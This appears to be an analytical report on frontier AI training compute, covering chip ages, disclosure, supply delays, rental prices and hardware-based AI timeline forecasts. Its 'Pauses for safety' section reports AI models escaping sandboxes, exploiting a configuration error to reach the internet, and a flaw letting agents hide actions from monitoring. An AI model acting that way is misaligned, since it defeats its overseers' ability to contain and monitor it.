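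Missing records could instead make Epoch's figure for a chip's lifespan too low. Epoch identified the chips behind 64 of 88 frontier models and narrowed down the possibilities for the rest. It found that 9 of the remaining models could still change the result if any of them used an old chip after that chip's last recorded use.

### The age of the chips in known runs

For the largest models since 2020, the age of the hardware when training began can be roughly estimated. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Epoch has estimated the dates for GPT-4.5. The other start dates in the table are estimated by counting back from publication, allowing about three months for training and two or three for testing.

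Developers disclosed only some details of their 2026 training runs. OpenAI gave the number and location of Astra's GPUs, while Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems, which belong to the same generation. Mistral says it used 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs for Large 4, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. With so few chips, Large 4 is probably not a frontier model by computation, but it is one of the few 2026 models whose developer named both the type and number of GPUs used.

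Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to the model's documentation, as summarized by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Google trained it on TPUs, its own AI chips. Mowshowitz does not mention which generation, so we can't tell from his summary how old the hardware was.

| Model | Published | Chip | Chip on sale from | Run start | Hardware age at the start |
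|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | V100 | 2017 | Around the end of 2019 (estimate) | About 2.5 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A100 (secondhand reports) | 2020 | Mid-2022 (estimate) | About 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | Late 2022 | Early 2024 (estimate) | About 1.5 years |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | H100 (estimate) | Late 2022 | May 2024 (estimate) | About 1.5 years |
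| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Mainly H100 (estimate) | Late 2022 | Around the start of 2025 (estimate) | About 2 years |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | GB200 | Late 2024 | Unknown | At most 1.5 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Grace Blackwell | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 (estimate) | About 1.5 years |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | TPU, generation unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 (preview) | Grace Blackwell | Late 2024 | Unknown | Less than 2 years |

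The start dates could easily be wrong by three months, but this would change the hardware age by only that much. Grok 4's start date is less certain than the others because xAI seems to have built it on the same base model as Grok 3. If that earlier training counts, the run started in 2024.

The chips in the table were newer than the average in the 2023 study, and most of these developers were using the newest generation Nvidia sold. OpenAI probably started training GPT-4 before H100s went on sale, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 before Blackwell chips went on sale. The chips were one to three years old because new generations appear only every two years or so and building a large cluster takes time. So a chip's age doesn't prove that the developer passed over a better one.

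OpenAI knew that a better chip was coming when it started training GPT-4. Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022, about two months before the run seems to have begun. Epoch's count of Nvidia's total computing power first includes the H100's generation in the first quarter of 2023, so waiting would have delayed the run by more than half a year. By the rule for chip generations, even a developer with ten months until its deadline should wait no more than five months for a chip twice as good. OpenAI was therefore right to start on A100s, though it may not have done this calculation.

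A new generation of chips also spreads slowly after it goes on sale. In Epoch's count, the A100 and H100 generations each took five quarters from their first appearance to make up more than half of Nvidia's total computing power. A developer that could afford the new chips but could not get them early in that period had to train on older ones or wait.

### How often the hardware is unknown

Developers disclose their training hardware less often than a table of the best-known models suggests. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For more than 40%, they found no public sign of which chips the developer had used for training. Epoch's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed models,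 which users cannot download. Some of Epoch's entries come from other sources, so the share of developers that report their hardware themselves is even lower.

Records of a model's hardware may not be detailed enough to show how old the hardware was. Ríos and colleagues counted a reference to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, as a sign that the developer had trained on Nvidia hardware, which identifies the manufacturer but not the chip generation. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have been linked to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that neither discloses which chips it used for which model.

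These gaps probably bias the record toward newer hardware. Developers may be more willing to announce that they trained on the newest chips than on old ones, and chipmakers have a strong incentive to publicize a successful model trained on their latest product, as Huang did with Astra. The average frontier run may therefore use older hardware than the runs in the table.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

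OpenAI had more computing power in 2025 than in 2024, but it probably used less of it to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Each earlier model in the series had taken roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its main run alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

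Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to better methods and a lack of time. Developers had typically used 100 times as much computation on pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text, as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found new ways to improve a model's reasoning in post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, pre-training a model would cost $20 million instead of $200 million, while post-training would still cost $2 million.

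OpenAI could have obtained a better result by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more high-quality training data and more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model. Epoch believes that OpenAI had too little time for this because of competition. Anthropic's models had been better than OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5, the smaller model, as early as November 2023. OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch inferred these motives from outside the company, so they are less certain than the estimate that GPT-5's training run was smaller.

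In terms of the fixed-deadline model, algorithmic efficiency jumped when the deadline was close. A developer can then use the better methods to make a somewhat better model now or a much better one later. OpenAI seems to have chosen the earlier date, as in the race between rivals described above.

Despite the smaller run, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch's estimates, which rely on leaked projections. Final training runs account for only a small part of such spending. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, or 8% of the 2024 total, at the middle of Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, the duration and the rental price. Much of the rest probably went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released.

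Inferring the date of a particular model from the growth of hardware is risky. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew by about 5x a year, or about 56x in total. Yet most of the best models of that period used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. Developers carried out larger runs, but the resulting models were not clearly better. A correct forecast of the largest run would therefore have overestimated the computation used by most of the leading models.

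Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. Developers had been able to expand post-training quickly only because it started from a small base, and Epoch thought they could not keep up that pace for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run suggests that this was correct. But if the estimated start dates are right, Astra's run started about two years after GPT-4.5's, and OpenAI's supply of chips grew throughout that time.

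## Reported delays: chips, memory, power and safety pauses

A developer that has decided on a larger training run still needs others to make and deliver the chips, build the data center and connect the power. In 2026 the press reported delays to new chips and shortages of memory, and computing power became more expensive to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training because of safety problems.

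### From a chip's announcement to the run

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, presented Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in January 2026. The first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), so the gap was roughly seven to ten months. Nvidia said the largest cloud companies then took about a month to bring the systems into production, half as long as with Grace Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In November Nvidia announced a version of Rubin for scientific simulation, but it does not expect to have it ready until 2028.

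A cloud company can only move that fast if it already has a building with power ready for the chips. Epoch AI found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less to build. If construction takes two years, a developer that wanted a gigawatt of Rubin chips running in October 2026 had to start building in the autumn of 2024, more than a year before Huang presented Rubin. Developers therefore commit to a site before they know exactly how well its chips will perform or when they will arrive.

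For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the plan for the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains its models, is to install 100,000 GB200 chips first, then 200,000 GB300s, and finally 400,000 Rubin chips in 2027. Epoch AI includes this estimate in its data on AI supercomputers. The table compares Abilene with four other large sites. Most of its durations are plans or company claims.

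| Site | Reported schedule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Built in 122 days, launched in August 2024 | xAI's own claim |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 550,000 Blackwell chips in six to nine months, so by early or mid-2026 | Musk's forecast |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, Atlanta | 700 megawatts within 1.5 years | Plan |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 1.5 gigawatts within 2.5 years | Plan, but Microsoft paused some of the construction in January 2025 |
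| Abilene | 0.3 gigawatts running by April 2026, about 2.2 planned for 2027 | Epoch's estimate of progress, and a plan |

xAI put Colossus 1 in an existing factory, so the 122 days leave out much of the work that a new site needs. Colossus 2 was the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, but that does not tell us whether Musk met his schedule.

Despite these lags, the largest sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, or 3.3x a year. In Epoch AI's earlier data, the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5x a year since 2019. If training runs also get 1.4x longer each year, training computation at the largest site can grow about 4.6x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI has observed. Without longer runs, developers would need to use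 several sites for one run to keep up that pace.

The largest data centre is not always used for the largest training run. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, the data centre could have repeated Grok 4's training, the largest known run at the time, in about five weeks. One site therefore already had enough hardware for a larger run, but its owner had other uses for it or was not ready.

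There is little evidence that power has held up any particular run, although it is often blamed for delays. An Epoch AI essay in December 2025 argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Developers can build their own supply, although that adds another large project. Meta's planned site in Louisiana includes three gas turbines that supply 2,260 megawatts in total, and Epoch's data put the site's completion at around 2030. The boom has also raised the price of gas turbines, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate program will need many such supplies. Epoch AI projects that the program will reach more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, thirty times what was running at its Abilene site in April 2026, when six more American sites were under construction.

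Financing can also delay a building. Observer reports that Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space, with the guarantees taking effect one building at a time. Nvidia has another $32 billion in agreements with smaller cloud companies that still have to find financing and get their equipment running. These sums are a poor guide to how much computing power developers can use now.

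### Kyber and Rubin

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, Nvidia's next design for an AI server rack, had been delayed by more than a year. A rack is a cabinet that holds dozens of chips and connects them closely enough to work almost as one. Nvidia had planned to introduce Kyber in 2027 with Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version of Rubin, but SemiAnalysis now expected it in 2028 at the earliest, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* attributes the delay to the midplane, a circuit board that links the parts of the rack, which suppliers were finding extremely hard to make without defects.

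SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Nvidia kept a version with two dies and about half the performance. The two-die package should also cost less to make, so performance per dollar need not halve. The cancellation may matter most to customers who wanted very large systems of closely connected chips.

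Nvidia denied that Kyber was late. Suppliers in Taiwan thought the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). A week later the company said its roadmap was intact, and Huang promised large quantities of Rubin systems. He did not address the Kyber report, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia again described its roadmap as on track. That phrase gives no date for Kyber and could also describe a roadmap Nvidia had already revised.

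Even if SemiAnalysis is right, its report does not show that anyone's training run was delayed. Recent frontier runs started on chips that had been on sale for about a year and a half to two years. If that pattern held, the first frontier runs on a rack released in 2027 would have begun in 2028 or 2029. Developers also have time to change their plans, and Nvidia plans to make up for the shortfall by selling more Rubin chips in its existing rack design. A developer that believes the report and has a 2027 deadline would do better not to wait for Kyber.

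The evidence on Rubin is mixed. Nvidia says the platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, the fastest start in the company's history. But in November, the Taiwanese news report *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* (聯合新聞網) cited industry sources who said large-volume shipments had slipped from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. The sources blamed a shortage of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

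Both accounts may be accurate. Nvidia's data centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so Rubin made up less than a fifth of it. Rubin could have set a record in its first quarter while most customers were still receiving the previous generation, and the Taiwanese sources said GB300 servers remained the main product. Observer reports that Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had Rubin racks running in their clouds, so some developers could have used Rubin in 2026 while others had to wait for larger volumes.

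Rubin also arrived with lower specifications than Nvidia had first announced. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* compared old and new data sheets for a full rack. The speed at which its chips can read from memory fell 11%, from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes a second. The speed of each chip's connection to the others fell 17%, reportedly because Nvidia could not keep the signals clean enough at the higher speed.

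Slower memory and connections could reduce the share of peak speed that chips achieve in a large run. A developer that had waited for Rubin because of the earlier figures would then gain less than it expected, even if its chips arrived on time.

### The price of computation in 2026

Renting chips became more expensive in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *ai compute crisis 2026*, reported that the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in about two months. The table shows what a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at these prices, assuming that chips run at 40% of peak speed and that a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

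| Chip and date | Rent per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | $118 million |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million |
| Blackwell, about February 2026 | $2.75 | $76 million |
| Blackwell, April 2026 | $4.08 | $113 million |

A developer that waited six months from October 2025 to rent Blackwell chips instead of H100s would have saved only about 4%, even though Blackwell chips are 2.5 times as fast. This comparison is rough because the contracts may differ in length. A developer that waited until March to rent H100s would have paid 38% more than in October. Prices usually fall by a factor of 1.35 a year, which would have made H100s about 12% cheaper over those five months.

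The rise also makes the MIT FutureTech estimate mentioned earlier out of date, since it assumed a rent of $1.50 an hour. At the March price, the same run costs over 50% more.

Rents appear to have stayed high. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, were paying up to twice their original rate, Observer reports. Rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, were more than 60% higher than at its introduction. Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases. But the increases are consistent with the figures from the spring.

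The H100's rent rose by more than a third between October and March, although hardware is commonly assumed to lose value as it ages. Under the assumptions of Cottier and colleagues, a chip loses about 13% of its value in five months. A company that had bought H100s early had therefore made a good investment, even if it had no training run ready for them. But the higher rent also meant that the company gave up more income if it used the chips to train a model. The 90-day run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example takes 216 million chip-hours, which the owner could have rented out for about $370 million at the October price and $510 million at the March price.

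Prices fell, however, for customers who use finished models. Kress said that the price of tokens, the units by which AI services charge, had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Token prices can fall without training becoming cheaper, because better software and better-suited chips increase how much text each chip produces per hour. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6x.

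Nvidia honored the prices in existing purchase orders and absorbed the higher cost of components itself, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers that bought chips under those orders could still get better price-performance with each generation, while those that rented faced rising prices. As a result, price-performance based on purchase prices diverged in 2026 from the price that many users paid for computation.

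Buyers will soon pay more as well. Nvidia plans to raise prices for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027, but has not said by how much or on which products. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell to 74.8% in the quarter to October. It expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter and 72% to 73% for the following year. If costs stayed level, prices would have to rise by only about 4% to lift the margin from 71.5% to 72.5%, the midpoints of those two ranges. A larger increase would mean that Nvidia expects its costs to keep rising.

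### Memory and the shortage of chips

The cost of memory has drawn more attention than that of any other component. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's B200 cost about $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half. By May 2026, it estimated that memory made up nearly two-thirds of component costs across AI chips. The two figures cover different sets of chips, and newer chips carry more memory. But if the B200's other costs had stayed the same, its memory cost would have had to double, from $3,200 to $6,400, to reach two-thirds of the total.

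An extra $3,200 for memory is about a tenth of the price of a chip that sells for around $30,000. The rise in rents from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour adds up to more than $11,000 per chip over a year. Expensive memory therefore accounts for only a small part of the rise in rents. Most of it reflects what customers will pay when there are too few chips.

Memory matters more as a limit on how many chips anyone can make. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, while there were enough processor dies. Nvidia has responded by buying far ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion in October, and that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Of the total, $203 billion is for the financial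 year that begins in early 2027. These contracts secure Nvidia's supply but may leave less memory for its competitors.

Demand has kept ahead of this expansion. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated trends in the world's capacity for inference, the running of finished models. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Kress told investors in November that demand was still far above supply, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Growth in supply may also have slowed. Epoch AI estimated that global AI computing capacity was growing 3.3x a year in January, doubling every seven months, and 2.6x a year in November, though the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

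SemiAnalysis found that by early 2026, every type of GPU had sold out for on-demand rental, which is by the hour without a long contract. Customers who already had some would not give them up despite the higher prices. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. A startup that wanted a cluster for a three-month run would then have had to pay for three years or find someone to take over the rest of the contract.

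The shortage affects large developers too. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company was leaving some projects aside because it did not have enough computing power. This is stronger evidence of delay than a report about a rack, because a developer is describing its own decisions. Friar did not say which projects these were or whether they included a large training run.

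The biggest developers may still be able to expand by outbidding others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer that raises its share from 5% to 10% doubles its computing power even if the world's total stays the same. Shortages are therefore more likely to delay universities, startups and smaller companies than the developer of the next record-size training run, at least until the largest developers have taken most of the supply.

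In China, American export controls also restrict supply. Nvidia's forecasts assume that it will sell no data centre computing products there, and the US government issued new controls in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggling has made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. Forecasts of falling prices are of little use for predicting when a Chinese developer could start a run of a given size.

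### Pauses for safety

In August 2026 OpenAI held back a run for safety reasons, not because of the price or supply of hardware. After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI wrote in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

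OpenAI's delayed reinforcement learning run is the clearest case from 2026 of a large run that started late, because OpenAI itself identified the run and said when the hold ended. Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training run, so this case does not show that OpenAI started any main run late. The delay lasted weeks, whereas a new building can take years.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered both training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. They found ways to reach the internet and move between systems, and the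 company fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training.

Eleven days is roughly a tenth of the 90 to 120 days reported for Astra's training run. A developer that pauses for that long loses about a tenth of the run's computation if it keeps its release date, or 11 days if it can move the date. Leaving 100,000 Blackwell chips idle for 11 days would waste about $108 million at April 2026 rental prices, but a developer with more customers than it can serve could use many of them to run released models. New hardware also becomes available during a pause, but at growth of 2.6x a year, the world's computing capacity increases by only about 3% in 11 days, so this pause left little extra hardware to use when training resumed.

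Anthropic reported a narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August. The company said that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks. Anthropic could have continued training in other environments or changed the order of its work, so such a pause need not delay a model.

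OpenAI has resumed training, but its security problems may not be fully resolved. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

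OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. By then, anyone following the public record would have thought the pause had lasted over a month, about three times its actual length.

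## Forecasts that turn hardware prices into dates

Several well-known forecasts use the same method to predict the decade in which an AI system of a given size will exist. The forecaster estimates how much computation the system needs, divides that by the computation a dollar buys, and finds when the resulting cost will fall within a budget.

### The arithmetic

Consider a run of 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the size of Grok 4's. At $105 million per 10^26 FLOP, the early 2026 rental price in MIT FutureTech's essay, it would cost $105 billion. Suppose that the developer has $10 billion. If its budget can grow, the earlier formula for the wait gains a term b, the budget's growth rate, next to h, that of price-performance:

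years to wait = ln(cost today ÷ budget today) ÷ (h + b)

If price-performance grows 1.35x a year and the budget stays fixed, the developer waits 7.8 years, until late 2033. If the budget also doubles every year, it waits 2.4 years, until about the middle of 2028.

The same formula shows what a larger budget is worth. Multiplying the budget by a factor B brings the date forward by

years gained = ln B ÷ g

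where g is the rate at which the gap between cost and budget closes. With a fixed budget, g is just h, and ten times as much money brings the date forward by 7.7 years. If the budget was going to double every year anyway, g is h + b, and the same tenfold increase gains only 2.3 years. An error in the estimated size of the run works the same way in reverse. If the system turns out to need ten times as much computation, the date moves back by 7.7 or 2.3 years.

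A forecaster who wants to predict when a model will reach a given capability, rather than a given number of operations, also has to add the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to the denominator. If methods improve 3x a year, a developer with a doubling budget could match the performance of a 10^29 FLOP run using today's methods after 1.1 years. Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from this term.

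These dates mark when a model becomes affordable, not when it is released. The model that becomes affordable in mid-2028 would appear around mid-2029 if chips take half a year to arrive, training takes three months and testing takes another two or three.

There may also not be enough hardware to buy. Completing 10^29 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32 million H100s, or enough newer chips to match their speed. If the total computing power of Nvidia chips keeps growing 2.3x a year from its level at the end of 2024, this run would occupy almost half of it in mid-2028. Stretching the run to 8.6 months would reduce the share to about a sixth. A developer that tried to buy so much hardware at once would also push up the price the forecaster assumed.

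The formula gives a date for one developer with one budget, and other developers reach the same scale later as costs fall. On current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### A $1,000 brain or a $1 million one

An old disagreement about human-level hardware centers on the choice of budget. Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS on the retina. He judged that a robot vision program would need about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of a human retina, and he multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large. He expected a machine that fast to cost $1,000 in the 2020s, and he took that as the price at which it would be cheaper than a human.

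Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thought someone would build such a machine by the time it cost $1 million. A computer that lasts three years and does work worth around $50 an hour should be worth roughly that much. A $1,000 machine that worked only 40 hours a week for a few years would cost its owner about 16 cents an hour, and she saw no reason for buyers to wait for a price that low.

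The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Grace assumed that the price of computing fell tenfold every four years, at which rate it would take 12 years to fall by that factor. If the price falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, it would take 23 years.

Grace has the better argument about what a buyer would pay for a working machine. Moravec was thinking of scarce supercomputers that physicists needed more, so his argument is about availability as much as price. But neither threshold works well for the cost of training. A developer trains a model once and can then run many copies, so it may reasonably spend far more than one worker's labor is worth. Moravec himself expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then copy the results into every machine.

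Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast came true by his own measure, close to the date he gave. Grace converts his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using an empirical relationship between the two units. That much speed cost around $800 at the H100's 2025 price. The conversion is rough, and the price covers only the chip.

Grace's larger point was that nobody knew how much computation the brain does. She multiplied several published estimates by the price of hardware in 2015 and calculated when that much computation would cost $100 an hour, which is what a well-paid person earns. The last column repeats her calculation, assuming that prices fall more slowly.

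| Estimate of the brain's computing speed | Cost per hour in 2015 | Reaches $100 an hour if prices fall tenfold every four years | Reaches $100 an hour at 1.35x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | $3 | Already passed, in about 2009 | Already passed |
| Ray Kurzweil, 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Simulating the firing of neurons, 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Simulating the electrical behavior of cells, 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2069 |
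| Simulating the chemistry of cells, 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2092 |

The three simulation estimates come from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The corresponding costs range from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, more than 11 orders of magnitude. Even if hardware improves as fast as Grace assumed, this range spreads the date when a simulation becomes affordable over almost half a century. A better price forecast could not narrow that spread by much.

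The range is still informative, because each time hardware passes an estimate and the predicted AI does not arrive, the case that hardware alone decides the date gets weaker. Grace wrote that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware was all that mattered, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so either the brain does more computation than he thought or software matters a great deal.

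Prices have also fallen more slowly than she expected. At 2026 rents of $1.50 to $2.35 an hour, an H100 gives about 40 to 70 times as much speed per dollar as her 2015 figure. The tenfold improvement every four years that she expected would have given about 560 times as much. The computing speed that she expected to cost $100 an hour in 2027 cost $1,500 an hour or more in 2026. If speed per dollar grows 1.35x a year, the price will not reach $100 an hour until about 2035.

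The choice of price series can matter as much as the choice of budget. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware to simulate the firing of neurons. They got 2019 by extrapolating the price of supercomputers and 2042 by extrapolating the price of ordinary computers.

AI Impacts later made the method explicit. In AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), T is the number of years until hardware matches the brain at human cost:

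T = log_R(H ÷ C)

Here H is the computing speed per dollar at which a machine would be as cheap as a person, C is the speed a dollar buys now, and R is the yearly growth factor of price-performance. The cost of a person is $100 an hour for three years, or $2.6 million. The range for H spans a factor of about 30, the range for C spans a factor of about 100, and R lies between 1.16 and 1.78. These ranges put the date when a machine becomes as cheap as a person between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. Both ends use the slowest growth rate. At the fastest rate, the latest date is 10 or 11 years away. The group put a 30% chance on human-level hardware having already arrived, 45% on its arriving by 2040 and 25% on later, but said it was not confident in these numbers.

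### Three forecasts of large training runs

Later forecasters considered the cost of training a brain-sized program rather than the cost of running one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. In 2022, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, asked how long training runs could keep growing before they became too expensive. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected a leading company's hardware and training runs.

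| | Budget | Price of computing | Time lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending on the largest run keeps growing | Keeps falling, with a one-time gain from specialized chips | Dates the end of the run, not publication |
| CSET, 2022 | The whole US economy, as an outer limit | Constant, or halving every four or every two years | None for the cost limit, and a three-year run for the supply limit |
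| Dean, 2025 | The leading company's spending grows 2.4x a year | Speed per dollar grows about 1.4x a year | Gives each run a start and an end month |

Cotra's report gave several guesses at the computation that transformative AI would need. One was based on the computing power of the human brain, another on all the computation in a human lifetime, and another on the computation that evolution had performed. She weighted these guesses and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, which gave about a 46% chance that the required computation would be attainable by 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

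Cotra thought her price forecasts were the numbers in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had to weigh the recent slowdown in price declines against the longer, faster trend. But Scott Alexander finds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that she was fairly close on both prices and spending. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 1.3x a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates 3x.

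She had relied mainly on the image-recognition study that Sevilla and colleagues also used. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

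By Alexander's figures, the resulting growth in effective compute was 10.7x a year, compared with 3.6x in the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. About three-quarters of the difference, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better methods. Longer training runs, which neither forecaster included, account for some of the rest. The gap is wider in *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, which puts growth at about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x in the original.

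An error of this size can move dates by more than a decade. If a system is 30 years away at 3.6x a year, it is 16 years away at 10.7x. Alexander reports that with Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model puts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043. These dates would be later if Epoch's 3x estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. The estimates discussed earlier range from 1.6x to 60x.

More recent forecasts weren't necessarily better. Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to put predictions from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. The institute had asked 169 people, including 80 with strong forecasting records, about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. With the predictions from those 80, the model gave only a 35% chance that the computation would be attainable by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of the tournament's predictions about 2024 were already wrong in 2023,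 although they came two years after Cotra's.

Cotra's estimate of the amount of computation needed is more controversial. Alexander thinks that her weighted average has held up well and that correcting the growth rates nearly fixes the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong. The good record on prices and spending can't settle this, because it shows only that people can forecast when a run of a given size will be affordable, not that they know how large a run is needed.

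CSET started from an OpenAI analysis, which found that the computation used in the largest AI projects doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5x a year. If that growth continued and the price of computation stayed the same, one training run would cost as much as US annual GDP by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, the date would be November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, May 2027.

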